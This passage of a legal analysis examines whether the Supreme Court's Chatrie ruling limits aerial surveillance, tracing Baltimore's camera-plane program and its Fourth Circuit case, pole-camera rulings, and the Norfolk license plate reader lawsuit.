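As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to a drone or a camera plane. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers represented Chatrie, published a practice advisory on technologies the ruling might affect. It covers license plate readers, cell-tower records, keyword searches and conversations with AI chatbots, but not aerial video. Whether *Chatrie* limits aerial surveillance therefore still has to be argued by analogy, and the analogy is much closer for some kinds of aerial surveillance than for others.

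The parallel with *Chatrie* is closest for a wide-area archive. Suppose a plane photographs a city every day and police keep the images for a month. After a shooting, an analyst finds the dots near the scene, follows some of them backward and forward in time, and identifies a few from the addresses where they stop. This is very similar to what police did with Google's data, including the anonymous first step. Nobody under the plane was a suspect when it took the pictures. Kagan's database argument suggests that it should not matter if the analyst looks at only two hours.

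The core of this argument was made well before *Chatrie*. In *The Fourth Amendment in Age of Persistent Surveillance*, Pavletic (2017) argued that persistent aerial surveillance is a search, unlike the flights the Court had approved in the 1980s, because police can rewind a day of footage of a whole metropolitan area. The Fourth Circuit later relied on *Carpenter* to rule against Baltimore's camera planes. *Chatrie* adds an answer to the objection that a particular lookup was short. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that opposes warrantless plate readers, told The Record that the justices had looked at "what was in the database" and not only at what police accessed. EFF reads the ruling to mean that even short-term surveillance of people's movements through location data is a search.

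A prosecutor would first argue that aerial cameras record movements on public roads. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because phones go indoors, but an aerial camera sees only that a person enters a building, not what happens inside. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers and police drones, makes a similar argument for plate readers in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology*. It says that its cameras record separate sightings of vehicles on public roads and cannot follow anyone into a private space. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between public and private spaces comes from Kagan's opinion.

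In *Jones*, police tracked a car by GPS, mostly or entirely on public roads, and five justices still thought that four weeks of tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both endorsed that view, so being in public does not defeat a claim about long tracking. *Knotts* still allows at least some brief tracking in public with simple tools. The law is unsettled when police take a short look at someone's public movements from a long record of everyone's. Kagan's reasoning about the database favors the person in the video, but her reasoning about *Knotts* favors the police. *Chatrie* did not require her to choose, because phone data had both features.

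The holding is also about phones. Dreeben, in Just Security, calls the decision "narrow and incremental" and says the Court has "a particular romance with cell phones." Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar who had filed a brief supporting the government, considered the opinion expansive in its treatment of phones. He said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on a phone than in what they do at home. A lower court could reasonably apply the older cases to aerial cameras. Alito read the decision more broadly in his dissent, writing that all that now matters is whether police can easily get location information with a technology that did not exist in "an earlier age." A searchable archive of a city would meet that description, but a dissent's account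 of the majority's holding is not binding and is often exaggerated.

Police ownership of the footage is a weaker objection than it first appears. Kagan stressed that people use Location History as a personal journal and reasonably regard it as their own, which is not true of police footage, but she offered this as an additional reason for protection. The Court protected the cell-tower records in *Carpenter* even though they belonged to the carriers and most customers did not know they existed. Police who own the camera also cannot rely on the usual third-party doctrine, because the people they film did not give their locations to a business. They would have to argue, as in *Knotts* and *Ciraolo*, that those people exposed themselves to public view.

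Ownership does affect the vote count, because under Gorsuch's theory a person in an aerial image would seem to have no property in it. A challenge might therefore need all five justices in Kagan's majority. A case about weeks of continuous tracking could also attract Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* treated such tracking as a search, and Barrett, who accepts *Carpenter*. Neither Alito nor Barrett is likely to help someone whom police followed through two hours of stored video.

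*Chatrie* is much less useful for challenging one short drone flight. Kagan wrote that there is no grace period after she had already concluded that phone location records are private. Her reasoning explains why a small intrusion on something private is still a search, but it does not establish that a person walking down a street has anything private for the drone to intrude on. Otherwise, an officer who watched the same street for two minutes would also need a warrant, and Kagan gave no sign of wanting that. A 16-minute recording of one emergency call also does not give police an all-encompassing database.

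A large collection of aerial recordings might come to resemble Google's record, but *Chatrie* contains no test for when it would. Kim notes in *Modern Drone Surveillance* that drones now return to the same places day after day and feed their footage into searchable databases. According to Criminal Legal News' *Drones and License Plate Readers*, Flock Safety markets its drones as airborne plate readers, so its software could combine sightings from the air and the roadside. Kagan rejected a grace period partly because judges would have to decide how many hours were too many. For aerial video, they would have to decide how many flights, cameras or stored days make a database all-encompassing, which is no easier. Lower courts have already divided over a similar problem with plate readers on the ground, as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* reports.

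Courts would also have to decide what to do with the overflight rulings, which *Chatrie* left in place. John Wrench, another lawyer at the Institute for Justice, suggests a way around them in an article that Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026) summarizes. He argues that, after *Chatrie*, older privacy precedents extend to new situations only as far as their reasoning fits the Court's current approach. *Ciraolo* relied on what an airline passenger could see, and a passenger cannot retrace a car's past movements, so on Wrench's view a court need not extend *Ciraolo* to an archive of aerial footage.

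If a court decides that looking someone up in stored aerial video is a search, the questions now before the Fourth Circuit will matter to police with camera planes. Police could ask a judge for a warrant covering the hour and the few blocks around a shooting, then return for permission before following anyone farther or identifying them. That would answer Jackson's criticism of the later steps but not Chatrie's objection to the first, because police would still be looking at everyone on those blocks. If the Fourth Circuit accepts that objection, it is hard to see what warrant could authorize the lookup at all.

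## Baltimore's surveillance planes

Baltimore police have twice hired planes to photograph much of the city about once a second. They kept the first program, in 2016, from the public, but announced the second, in 2020, as a six-month experiment called Aerial Investigation Research (AIR). In a ruling on AIR, a federal appeals court held by one vote that police conduct a search when they look through such images. Outside researchers studied the 2020 flights, so there is unusually good evidence of how police used the images and how much the images helped.

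### The undisclosed flights of 2016

Persistent Surveillance Systems (PSS), a company from Dayton, Ohio, supplied the planes, cameras and analysts both times. In *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city*, Linderman (2016) reported that the company's plane flew roughly 100 times between January and August 2016 and took more than 1 million pictures in about 314 hours. Police did not at first tell the mayor, the city council or other elected officials about the flights.

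The public found out about the plane from a Bloomberg article that August. Police Commissioner Kevin Davis likened it to a "mobile CitiWatch camera," referring to the city's network of street cameras. The comparison was poor because a CitiWatch camera covers about two blocks, while the plane covered a large part of the city at once.

Police used the 2016 images for much more than violent crime. The Police Foundation, a research group that had helped arrange private funding for the flights, counted police briefings in 105 cases, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. Five of those cases were homicides, 15 were shootings and 42 concerned traffic. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University School of Law that later audited AIR, also found briefings on illegal dumping and dirt-bike riding.

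In October 2016, officials said the flights would continue despite public opposition (Morris, 2016), but the opposition ended them. Police had told Persistent Surveillance Systems (PSS) to keep every image, and four years later the company still had all of them.

### The 2020 pilot

The second program began much more openly. Commissioner Michael Harrison announced it in December 2019, and police held one public meeting before the pandemic forced them to stream the rest on Facebook. On April 1, 2020, the Board of Estimates, which approves city contracts, voted for it. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, covered the cost, initially about $3.7 million. The planes flew from May 1 to October 31.

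The contract called for three planes, each flying at least 40 hours a week. Police expected to photograph about 90% of the city for roughly 12 hours a day, weather permitting. For most of the pilot, PSS had only one or two working planes, so the company and the police had to choose where to fly. In the first five months, 99% of flights circled East and West Baltimore, where most residents are Black. By the end of the pilot, the planes had taken 6,683,312 images in about 1,917 hours.

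Police could use the images to investigate four kinds of "target crimes": homicides and attempted murders, shootings that injured someone, armed robberies, and carjackings. PSS was to keep images for 45 days, or longer if they were needed for an investigation.

### One pixel per person

PSS and the police said that each person appeared as one pixel in the images, a claim that can be checked against the camera's specifications. The planes' camera system, the HawkEye II, had 12 cameras pointing at different angles, and software joined their pictures into a single image covering about 32 square miles.

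- Twelve cameras with 16 million pixels each give 192 million pixels.
- Thirty-two square miles is about 83 million square meters.
- Dividing the area by the pixels gives about 0.43 square meters per pixel, which is a square 0.66 meters (2 feet 2 inches) on each side.

Seen from above, an adult is roughly half a meter across and fills about one pixel. An ordinary car covers about 8 square meters, or 19 pixels, which agrees with the 15 to 20 the auditors reported. A face is much smaller than a pixel, so zooming in cannot recover it.

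Other sources support both inputs, with some variation. Persistent Surveillance Systems' *HawkEye II EO* also gives 192 million pixels, but lists coverage of 64 square kilometers (about 25 square miles) and a resolution of half a meter. The same division with that smaller area gives 0.58 meters per pixel. The auditors and the appeals court both used 32 square miles. The auditors also gave 1.45 square feet per pixel for planes flying low, but their other numbers are consistent only if each pixel is 1.45 feet on a side, or 0.44 meters. At any of these resolutions, a person appears as one pixel or a few.

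The images were deliberately low-resolution. Persistent Surveillance Systems (PSS) could have photographed a smaller area in more detail, and the contract capped the resolution to protect privacy. But low resolution hides people's appearance, not their movements. Someone walking moves about two pixels between consecutive images, and a car at 30 miles an hour moves about 20, so an analyst viewing the images in order can usually tell which dot is which.

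### From a dot to a name

An AIR investigation normally went as follows:

1. A detective asked PSS for help with a crime and gave the time and place.
2. A PSS employee found the scene in the stored images and clicked on a person or car. The software moved to the next image, and the employee clicked on the same dot again. The clicks formed a track, which could run forward to where the person went or backward to where they had come from.
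3. Analysts labeled each track as a suspect, an associate, a possible witness, someone not involved, or undetermined.
4. Software showed the exact second at which a track passed a street camera. Analysts could take a still picture from a CitiWatch camera themselves, and detectives could check license plate readers or ask a shop for its video.
5. Detectives looked up the plate in motor vehicle records, showed the face to a witness, or ran it through face recognition software.

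PSS aimed to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and a full report within 72. In one case, analysts tracked a suspect past a store's camera, and detectives used the store's video and face recognition to identify and arrest him. Analysts tracked another person past more than 70 street cameras.

The planes were of limited use without cameras on the ground, but they also made those cameras more useful. A detective with only street cameras might have to watch hours of video to find one car, whereas the aerial track showed which camera to check and at what second. Ground cameras also helped analysts find a car again after losing it. If they lost a car at sunset, a plate reader could find it the next morning, or it might still be parked where they last saw it.

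An analyst needed at least two hours to follow someone through one hour of images, and clouds or traffic sometimes hid the person. But the Policing Project found that PSS had always had enough staff to do what police asked. Its trackers earned about $12 to $17 an hour, so the labor to follow one person for an hour cost as little as $24, not counting the planes. An hour of helicopter flight in Los Angeles costs over a hundred times as much.

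### The promised limits and actual use

Under the contract, the Policing Project audited the program's effects on civil liberties. Pandemic travel rules kept its staff from visiting, so they worked from documents, video calls and interviews with police and PSS. As far as they could tell, the program followed several of its limits but not the two that mattered most in court.

| What the contract promised | What the Policing Project found |
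|---|---|
| Flights only in daylight | PSS complied |
| Investigations only of target crimes | PSS complied, but also tracked possible witnesses and people who met suspects |
| No live tracking, except in an emergency at the commissioner's written request | The closest PSS came was a delay of a few hours |
| Tracks to and from crime scenes | Police also requested tracks that started elsewhere |
| Images kept for 45 days unless a case needed them | PSS kept most images for longer, with no end date |
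| An independent auditor of PSS's operations | The auditor began work in July, two months after the flights started |

Police called the additional tracks "supplemental requests," a term that does not appear in the contract. The department's lawyers approved them, and police used them when the planes had not captured the crime, often because it happened at night. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked people who came and went. In another, they followed a car on three different days and listed 11 places where it stopped. PSS told its analysts to cover no more than four days per request, hoping to stay under the seven days at issue in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Detectives could, however, make more than one request in the same case.

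Requiring police to start tracking at a crime scene is a useful limit because an outsider can check whether someone reported a robbery at that place and time. If police may start from a relative's house, they decide whom to follow and for how long, and their reasons are much harder to audit. Police did refuse to use the planes to find people with outstanding arrest warrants, because they decided that the contract did not allow it.

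The 45-day limit on keeping images also failed. Detectives were unfamiliar with the program and slow to request images, so police and PSS deleted nothing for the first three months. After that, whenever a request turned up something relevant, PSS kept every image from that day. PSS said its software could not reliably save only part of an image, but it also preferred to keep whole days in case prosecutors or defense lawyers wanted them. Requests were so frequent that PSS kept the images from most days, and police could use them in other investigations.

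### How much the planes helped

Most target crimes happened outside the planes' coverage. The Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020) counted 778 target crimes from May through July. Planes were in the air during 181 of them, and 96 of those, about one in eight of the total, happened within the area the planes were photographing.

Police solved a somewhat larger share of the cases in which they had aerial evidence. For those first three months, WMAR, a local television station, reported that police had closed 21% of these cases by arrest, compared with 16% of other cases. Police later reported having aerial evidence in 107 of 874 cases, with provisional closure rates of 24% for those cases and 18% for the others, according to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*.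 Police said they did not yet have enough data for a firm conclusion.

The research organization RAND (2021) made a better comparison in its interim results. Many of Baltimore's solved crimes end in an arrest at the scene or soon afterward, without any need for aerial evidence, so RAND looked at cases that police had not solved within a day. The clearance rate was 7 percentage points higher for those with aerial evidence, a statistically significant difference. But the program provided evidence in only 10% of the crimes it was meant to help with, so even if the planes caused the whole difference, they would raise the city's overall clearance rate by less than one percentage point.

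The planes also may not have caused the whole difference. They could help only with outdoor crimes committed by day in decent weather, and those crimes are probably more likely than others to have witnesses and usable street video. Night flights would have covered many more crimes, but they would also have closed the gaps in tracking that the city's lawyers relied on in court.

Although the program drew a lawsuit, the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020) describes a survey of almost 850 residents that found some support for it. Police received 63 complaints, 43 of them about noise.

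### The district court and the first appeal

Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore advocacy group, and two residents sued the police on April 9, 2020, before the flights began. One of the residents, Erricka Bridgeford, leads an anti-violence campaign and visits the scenes of shootings soon after they happen, so the planes were more likely to record her than most people. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the program while the case continued. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win and that, without the order, they would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair.

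Judge Richard Bennett barred the planes from taking pictures until he held a hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, but on April 24 he refused the injunction. He described people in the images as tiny dots and thought that nights and bad weather would prevent police from tracking anyone over several days. He considered the planes far less intrusive than phone location records, and far less intrusive than the pole cameras and low flights that courts had already allowed.

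A three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit agreed, 2–1, on November 5, a few days after the last flight. The police had told the court, and the majority believed, that AIR could follow someone for 12 hours at most, that it followed only people who had been at the scene of a violent crime, and that PSS deleted images after 45 days unless a prosecution needed them.

Three weeks later the Policing Project sent the court its audit, with a brief explaining that the ruling rested on incorrect facts. The Project had warned the city's lawyers before the oral argument, by phone and in writing. The lawyers had filed a correction, but in it they still suggested that every track led back to a crime scene. They later said that by "tracking over the course of several days" they had meant a single uninterrupted track. That is a very narrow reading, since no one had thought that planes that landed every evening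 could do this. In December the full court agreed to rehear the case.

### The full court's ruling

On June 24, 2021, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed Bennett by 8 votes to 7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Chief Judge Roger Gregory, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the majority. He held that accessing AIR's data is a search, because police can use it to draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements, and that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by operating the program without a warrant.

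Gregory thought *Carpenter* decided the case. AIR recorded everyone outdoors in the city during the day and kept the record for at least 45 days, so police could choose a suspect later and look back through it. He compared this to putting an ankle monitor on every resident. The city's lawyers replied that police in *Carpenter* had requested records of a suspect they had already identified, whereas AIR started with an unknown dot. Gregory thought this made AIR worse, because phone companies had created the records in *Carpenter*, but in Baltimore the government recorded the entire population and then searched the recordings itself.

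He then addressed the gaps in coverage. The GPS tracker in *United States v. Jones* (2012) had recorded only one car, and the cell towers in *Carpenter* had placed a phone only within a wide area, but both had revealed a great deal. Because most people travel by day and spend the night at home, analysts who followed someone to a house in the evening could start again from there in the morning. With other information, police could often identify "the people behind the pixels."

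The plaintiffs had offered a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four random location points were enough to single out 95% of them. The study is weaker evidence than Gregory suggested, because the phone records linked each person's points over 15 months, while an AIR track might end at any doorway. An analyst then had to decide whether the dot that came out was the same person. The street cameras and plate readers are better evidence, because police could use them both to resume a lost track and to identify the person.

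Bennett had considered those other tools separately, reasoning that adding a plane to an investigation did not turn the whole investigation into a search. Gregory answered that the plaintiffs were challenging only the use of the aerial data. But a court still has to consider what police can learn by combining that data with other information. In *Carpenter*, too, police had needed other information to turn tower records into a log of one man's travels. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court found a search even though agents had to infer what was happening inside the house from a thermal image.

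The overflight rulings of the 1980s did not change Gregory's mind because, in his view, they concerned separate operations against particular targets. He thought it hardly mattered that Baltimore's camera was on a plane, since the objection was to a database of everyone's movements rather than to what a single picture showed.

### The dissent

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's main dissent is strongest on how long the tracks were. Bennett had found that AIR could follow a person for no more than 12 hours, and Gregory conceded that many tracks were "shorter snippets of several hours or less." Wilkinson argued that the majority had turned *Carpenter*, a narrow ruling, into a ban on nearly all warrantless tracking in public. He also could not see how anonymous dots on public streets could be more private than the backyard in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), which officers had examined from 1,000 feet.

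*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) weakened the argument about length by rejecting a grace period for phone location data, at least if its reasoning also applies to aerial images. Wilkinson also argued that AIR took hours of human work, while phone records were cheap and easy to search. That point looks less persuasive given how little PSS paid its trackers, and better tracking software would weaken it further.

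Wilkinson also compared AIR to the roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers that the Supreme Court upheld in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990). Police at a checkpoint stop whoever drives up, much as AIR tracked whoever was near a shooting. He asked why the government could stop drivers to prevent drunk driving but could not track people near shootings in a city that had 335 murders in 2020. But the Supreme Court later limited this reasoning in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), when it struck down checkpoints whose main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime, which was also AIR's main purpose.

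A more practical objection is that the ruling might push cities toward worse surveillance. Chicago had at least 35,000 street cameras, which officers could turn and zoom, and *Carpenter* did not restrict such cameras. A city that cannot use planes may buy more cameras that show faces. Wilkinson preferred to let elected officials make that choice and pointed to the support AIR had from churches, business groups and the governor. The Policing Project also wanted elected officials to decide but did not think they really had. The Board of Estimates held the only formal vote, a yes or no on a contract that the police and PSS had written. The city council had little say because state law left control of the police department with Maryland's legislature.

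Wilkinson had good reason to complain about the evidence. Bennett had decided within weeks, on a record of fewer than 100 pages, and an appeals court normally defers to the trial judge's view of the facts. Gregory replied that he was not relying on the audit, and that even the small record showed Bennett had misunderstood what the program could do. But a fuller record would probably have hurt the police, because it would have included the tracks that went on for days.

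The court was less evenly divided about privacy than the 8–7 vote suggests. Only five of the seven dissenters backed the part of Wilkinson's opinion that defended AIR under the Fourth Amendment. Judge Allison Rushing joined only his objections to deciding the appeal and granting an injunction. Judge Albert Diaz called the constitutional question close and dissented only because he thought the case was over.

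### Whether there was still a case

A case is moot when a court can no longer do anything to help the winning side, and federal courts may not decide moot cases. By the time the full court heard arguments in March 2021, the planes had not flown for four months. Baltimore had a new mayor who opposed the program, and the city had canceled the contract. In January, police and PSS had deleted most of the images.

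They kept what they thought lawyers might need in about 200 cases, roughly 150 of which were still open investigations. For each case, they kept images taken from 15 minutes before the first point on a track to 15 minutes after the last, cropped to within a quarter mile of the track. The police put the remaining data at 14.2% of the total, or 953,337 images. That percentage seems to be based on the number of images, so the share of the original picture area that survived must have been smaller, because each image was cropped. The cropping is a little surprising because PSS had earlier kept whole days of images, partly because it could not reliably save pieces of them.

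The majority held that the case was not moot because the plaintiffs had asked the court to stop police from accessing the images, and police still had some. Gregory noted that these were the images police had wanted, and that they had found them only by recording everyone. He was also unpersuaded by the city's assurance that the program would not return, since the city's lawyer had answered "Not under this Mayor" when asked whether it could restart.

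The dissenters thought the remaining dispute was too small to justify a major constitutional ruling. The majority had said that police need not destroy the images and could probably pass them to prosecutors and defense lawyers, which was the main reason police wanted to keep them. The plaintiffs seem to have gained little in practice from this part of the order. But if police could always end such a case by canceling the program and deleting most of the data, courts might never rule on short experiments like this one. Wilkinson answered that the case could have continued before Bennett, who could have found out exactly what police still had and who could see it.

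The case returned to Bennett, who granted the preliminary injunction on November 29, 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Memorandum Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The two sides settled in February 2022. The settlement bars the city from setting up a similar program, according to the ACLU of Maryland's case page, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore City Police Department* (2020, later updated).

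### What the ruling leaves open

The decision binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Judges elsewhere, and state judges in those five states, may choose whether to follow it. Its reasoning covers any police program that records most of a city's outdoor movements for weeks and lets officers look people up without a warrant. It is less clear whether that reasoning covers several similar practices.

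Police can probably still send an aircraft to a single incident. Gregory distinguished AIR from operations against particular targets, so the ruling does not prevent a helicopter crew from following a robber's car. A harder case would be a wide-area plane that takes off after a shooting, photographs the district for two hours, and keeps only the images that show the suspect. Police could not use it to look back at the days before the crime, an ability that was central to Gregory's reasoning, but they would still have recorded thousands of uninvolved people.

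The opinion is also ambiguous about whether police need a warrant to take the pictures. Gregory treated the search as occurring when police access the data, which would let a city photograph everyone every day and need a warrant only to look at the images. But he also wrote that operating the program without a warrant was unconstitutional, and he described the plaintiffs as challenging the creation of the database itself. A police department that built an archive and promised not to open it would be relying on the first reading. If it won, the Fourth Amendment might not limit how long it could keep the images.

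The court also did not say what would make a warrant valid. It objected to "warrantless access," which implies that police could view the images with a judge's approval, perhaps those of one crime scene over one hour. But Gregory also compared AIR to a general search, and such a warrant would not change how police had collected the images. The same court's pending decision on the *Chatrie* warrant may settle much of this question.

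In March 2026, Persistent Surveillance Systems was still advertising aerial cameras for sale, including a newer system, VISION-RL, that can watch up to 20 square miles continuously. Its main camera has the same half-meter resolution that the company lists for the HawkEye II, but buyers can add high-resolution "spotter" cameras to zoom in on particular places within the view. With those, police might not need street cameras to identify a person who appears as a dot in the main camera's images.

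## Pole cameras and Norfolk's license plate readers

Pole cameras and license plate readers record far less than Baltimore's planes, which recorded nearly everyone outdoors across much of the city. A pole camera watches one building or corner, and a plate reader photographs a car only as it passes. Court rulings on these devices still matter for drones, which can hover over one house for weeks or record the same person briefly on many separate flights. The pole camera cases concern how long police may watch one place without a warrant, and a lawsuit over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, concerns how many separate sightings amount to tracking.

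### Eighteen months outside a house

Police usually mount a pole camera on a utility pole near a suspect's home. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), agents investigating a methamphetamine ring used three pole cameras without a warrant to watch Travis Tuggle's house in Mattoon, Illinois, and the area around it for about 18 months. The cameras ran day and night, and agents could zoom, pan and tilt them from their office and replay the video later. The agents counted more than 100 visits that they took to be drug deliveries.

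The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the agents had not conducted a search. Judge Joel Flaum first considered what the cameras showed at any one moment. Tuggle had not hidden the front of his house from the street, and video cameras are in general public use, which favors the government under *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Flaum then considered the 18 months as a whole. The cameras had recorded an "important sliver" of Tuggle's life, but they could not follow him when he drove away, so they had not captured the whole of his movements, which *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) protects.

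Flaum was uneasy about this result. He conceded that no police force would have kept agents on three poles for a year and a half, so comparing the cameras to a human lookout was unrealistic. He also worried that, under the *Katz* test, police can record more without a warrant as more households install doorbell and security cameras. He thought any remedy had to come from the Supreme Court or Congress. The majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since resisted the idea that privacy should shrink in this way.

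### Three courts that were less sure

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, divided evenly on the same issue in *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022). Federal agents had pointed a camera at a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for eight months. They could zoom in to read license plates, and they kept a searchable recording. Three judges thought this was a search, because no neighbor or passer-by could have compiled such a record of who came and went. The other three relied on the statement in *Carpenter* that it did not call security cameras into question. All six agreed that prosecutors could use the video. The three who found a search applied the good-faith exception, because the agents had followed a 2009 First Circuit precedent.

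Two state supreme courts ruled against the police. In *People v. Tafoya* (2021), police in Colorado Springs, acting on a tip about a drug stash house, recorded Rafael Tafoya's property for three months with a pole camera. The camera could see over a privacy fence into the backyard, and officers could pan and zoom it remotely. The prosecution pointed out that a neighbor could see into the yard from an outdoor staircase. The Colorado Supreme Court replied, in effect, that no neighbor would watch from there for three months, and held that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. It distinguished *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) and *Florida v. Riley* (1989) because the officers in those cases had flown over only briefly.

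*Commonwealth v. Mora* (2020) went further in one respect, because the homes had no fence to block the view. Massachusetts's highest court held that investigators had conducted searches under the state constitution when they watched one suspect's home by camera for 169 days and another's for 62. It reasoned that the time and money police had to spend on long surveillance had traditionally protected people from it, and that privacy should not depend on whether a person can afford a high fence. The court did not treat the use of the investigators' other cameras, which recorded the defendants only occasionally and away from home, as a search. It sent the case back for a judge to decide whether investigators had probable cause when they installed the two cameras at the homes.

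| Case | What police watched | For how long | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tuggle* (7th Cir. 2021) | Outside of a house | About 18 months | No |
| *Moore-Bush* (1st Cir. 2022) | Front of a house and its driveway | About 8 months | Judges split 3–3 |
| *Tafoya* (Colo. 2021) | Yard, driveway and fenced backyard | 3 months | Yes, under the Fourth Amendment |
| *Mora* (Mass. 2020) | Two homes | 169 and 62 days | Yes, under the state constitution |

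The judges in these four cases disagreed about what to compare the cameras with. Flaum asked how much of Tuggle's life the cameras had missed, while the state courts asked whether any person could have watched a home so closely for so long. Duration did not decide the cases, because the longest surveillance was lawful and the shortest was not. Officers could control the cameras remotely in all four, so that did not decide them either.

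Federal appeals courts have mostly sided with Flaum. In *United States v. Hay* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, held that recording a man's house on video for 68 days was not a search. A Colorado defendant's rights may therefore depend on whether state or federal prosecutors bring the case.

*Tafoya* is the most useful of these cases for someone watched by a drone, because the camera's height let police see over the fence. If police used drones in relays to watch a backyard for three months, a court that follows *Tafoya* should require a warrant. A court that follows *Tuggle* might not, although Flaum's reasoning about a house front that anyone could see would not apply to a fenced yard. None of the four cases settles whether police need a warrant to fly a drone over the same yard for ten minutes every day.

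*Chatrie* weakens *Tuggle*'s reasoning that the cameras captured only a small part of someone's life. Police in *Chatrie* obtained only two hours of location data, and the Court still found a search. But *Chatrie* does not undermine Flaum's other reason, that the front of the house was in plain view. The result is rather odd, because police may need a warrant for two hours of a man's phone records but not for 18 months of video of his front door.

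### Norfolk's 176 cameras

A plate reader collects much less about any one person than a pole camera does, but a city can have hundreds of plate readers. Norfolk's police planned to rent 20 from the company Flock Safety in 2022. As more money became available, they increased the order to 172 and later added four, one of which is not active, according to *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), the appeal brief of two drivers who sued the city. Each camera costs $2,500 a year. The police placed them where suspects were likely to drive, tried to leave no routes around them, and covered the roads into and out of the city. The police chief told the city council that people could hardly drive far "without running into a camera somewhere," according to the case page of the Institute for Justice, which represents the drivers.

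The 176 cameras form 75 clusters, according to *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a summary by Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon (2026) for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that supports the drivers. Police can also use 43 more readers in the city, which belong to owners such as Norfolk State University and Home Depot.

Each reader photographs about 97% of passing cars. Software reads the plate and records the car's make, color and distinctive features, such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so police can often find a car even when the plate is unreadable. Over 29 days in spring 2025, the system recorded about 41 million vehicles, or 1.4 million a day. It kept records for 30 days until July 2025, when a new state law cut the period to 21 days. Officers may download records and keep them longer.

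Officers have never needed a warrant or a supervisor's approval to search these records. For the first two years, the police department did not check why they were searching. By the time someone looked at the logs in May 2025, there had been more than 230,000 searches. One officer had repeatedly entered "protestor identification" as the reason, and another had typed "la la la la."

### Three sightings a day

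Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington, a healthcare worker who lives in Portsmouth and often drives to Norfolk, sued the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. They learned from the city's records how often the cameras had recorded their cars starting on February 19, 2025. The records cover 134 days for Schmidt, ending on July 2, and 135 days for Arrington, ending on July 3.

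| Record | Calculation | Readings per day |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's car, Norfolk police cameras | 475 ÷ 134 | 3.5 |
| Schmidt's car, all Flock cameras in the region | 526 ÷ 134 | 3.9 |
| Arrington's car, Norfolk police cameras | 324 ÷ 135 | 2.4 |
| Arrington's car, all Flock cameras in the region | 849 ÷ 135 | 6.3 |
| Phone in *Carpenter* | Figure from the opinion | 101 |
| Phone in *Chatrie* | Figure from the opinion | 720 |

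The phone in *Carpenter* produced nearly 30 times as many location readings a day as Norfolk's cameras did for Schmidt's car, and the phone in *Chatrie* produced about 200 times as many. A full 21-day archive would hold only about 74 sightings of his car, fewer than Carpenter's phone produced in one day.

These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. A phone on a nightstand logs the same location all night, while a plate reader records nothing while the car is parked, so each sighting is more likely to be informative. A reader also shows exactly where the car was, whereas the cell-tower records in *Carpenter* placed the phone only within a wide area. However, a plate reader tracks the car rather than its owner, who may have lent it to someone.

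### What an officer could infer

Both sides hired experts to explain what the sightings could reveal. The drivers' expert, mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, simulated more than 15,000 typical trips in Norfolk. About 79% of the trips passed at least one police camera. In 55%, an officer could infer part of the route because it lay between a first and a last sighting.

People repeat their trips, which gives the police more chances to trace them. If someone has six regular trips and each has a 55% chance of being traceable in this way, the chance that none is traceable is 0.45 to the sixth power, or less than 1%. In Higdon-Topaz's model, the chance of tracing at least one trip was 99.4%, and the chance of tracing at least three was 77.9%. The simpler calculation assumes the trips are independent, but most of them start on the same street, so a person who lives in a gap between cameras may have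 several untraceable trips.

The drivers' other expert, the crime analyst Andrew Wheeler, worked from the real records. The cameras recorded Arrington's car 14 times on one day, and Wheeler explained how an officer could tell when she visited her father and for how long. He also worked out when Schmidt went to the supermarket. He admitted these inferences were not certain.

Norfolk's expert, the economist Valentin Estevez, emphasized the gaps in the cameras' coverage, calculating an average of 47.5 minutes and 3.5 miles between sightings of Schmidt's car and similar gaps for Arrington's. His daily averages, 3.2 and 2.1, were slightly lower than those in the table. But he had first discarded about half of the raw data because the plate was missing or incomplete, even though Flock's software can often find such cars by their other features.

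### The ruling of January 2026

Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He accepted that the drivers had standing to challenge the collection and storage of their data. But he held that surveillance becomes a search only when it records all or "nearly the whole" of someone's movements. He found that Norfolk's cameras recorded people too rarely and at too few places to do that. A city spokesperson called the program "fully compliant with the Constitution," according to Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional*.

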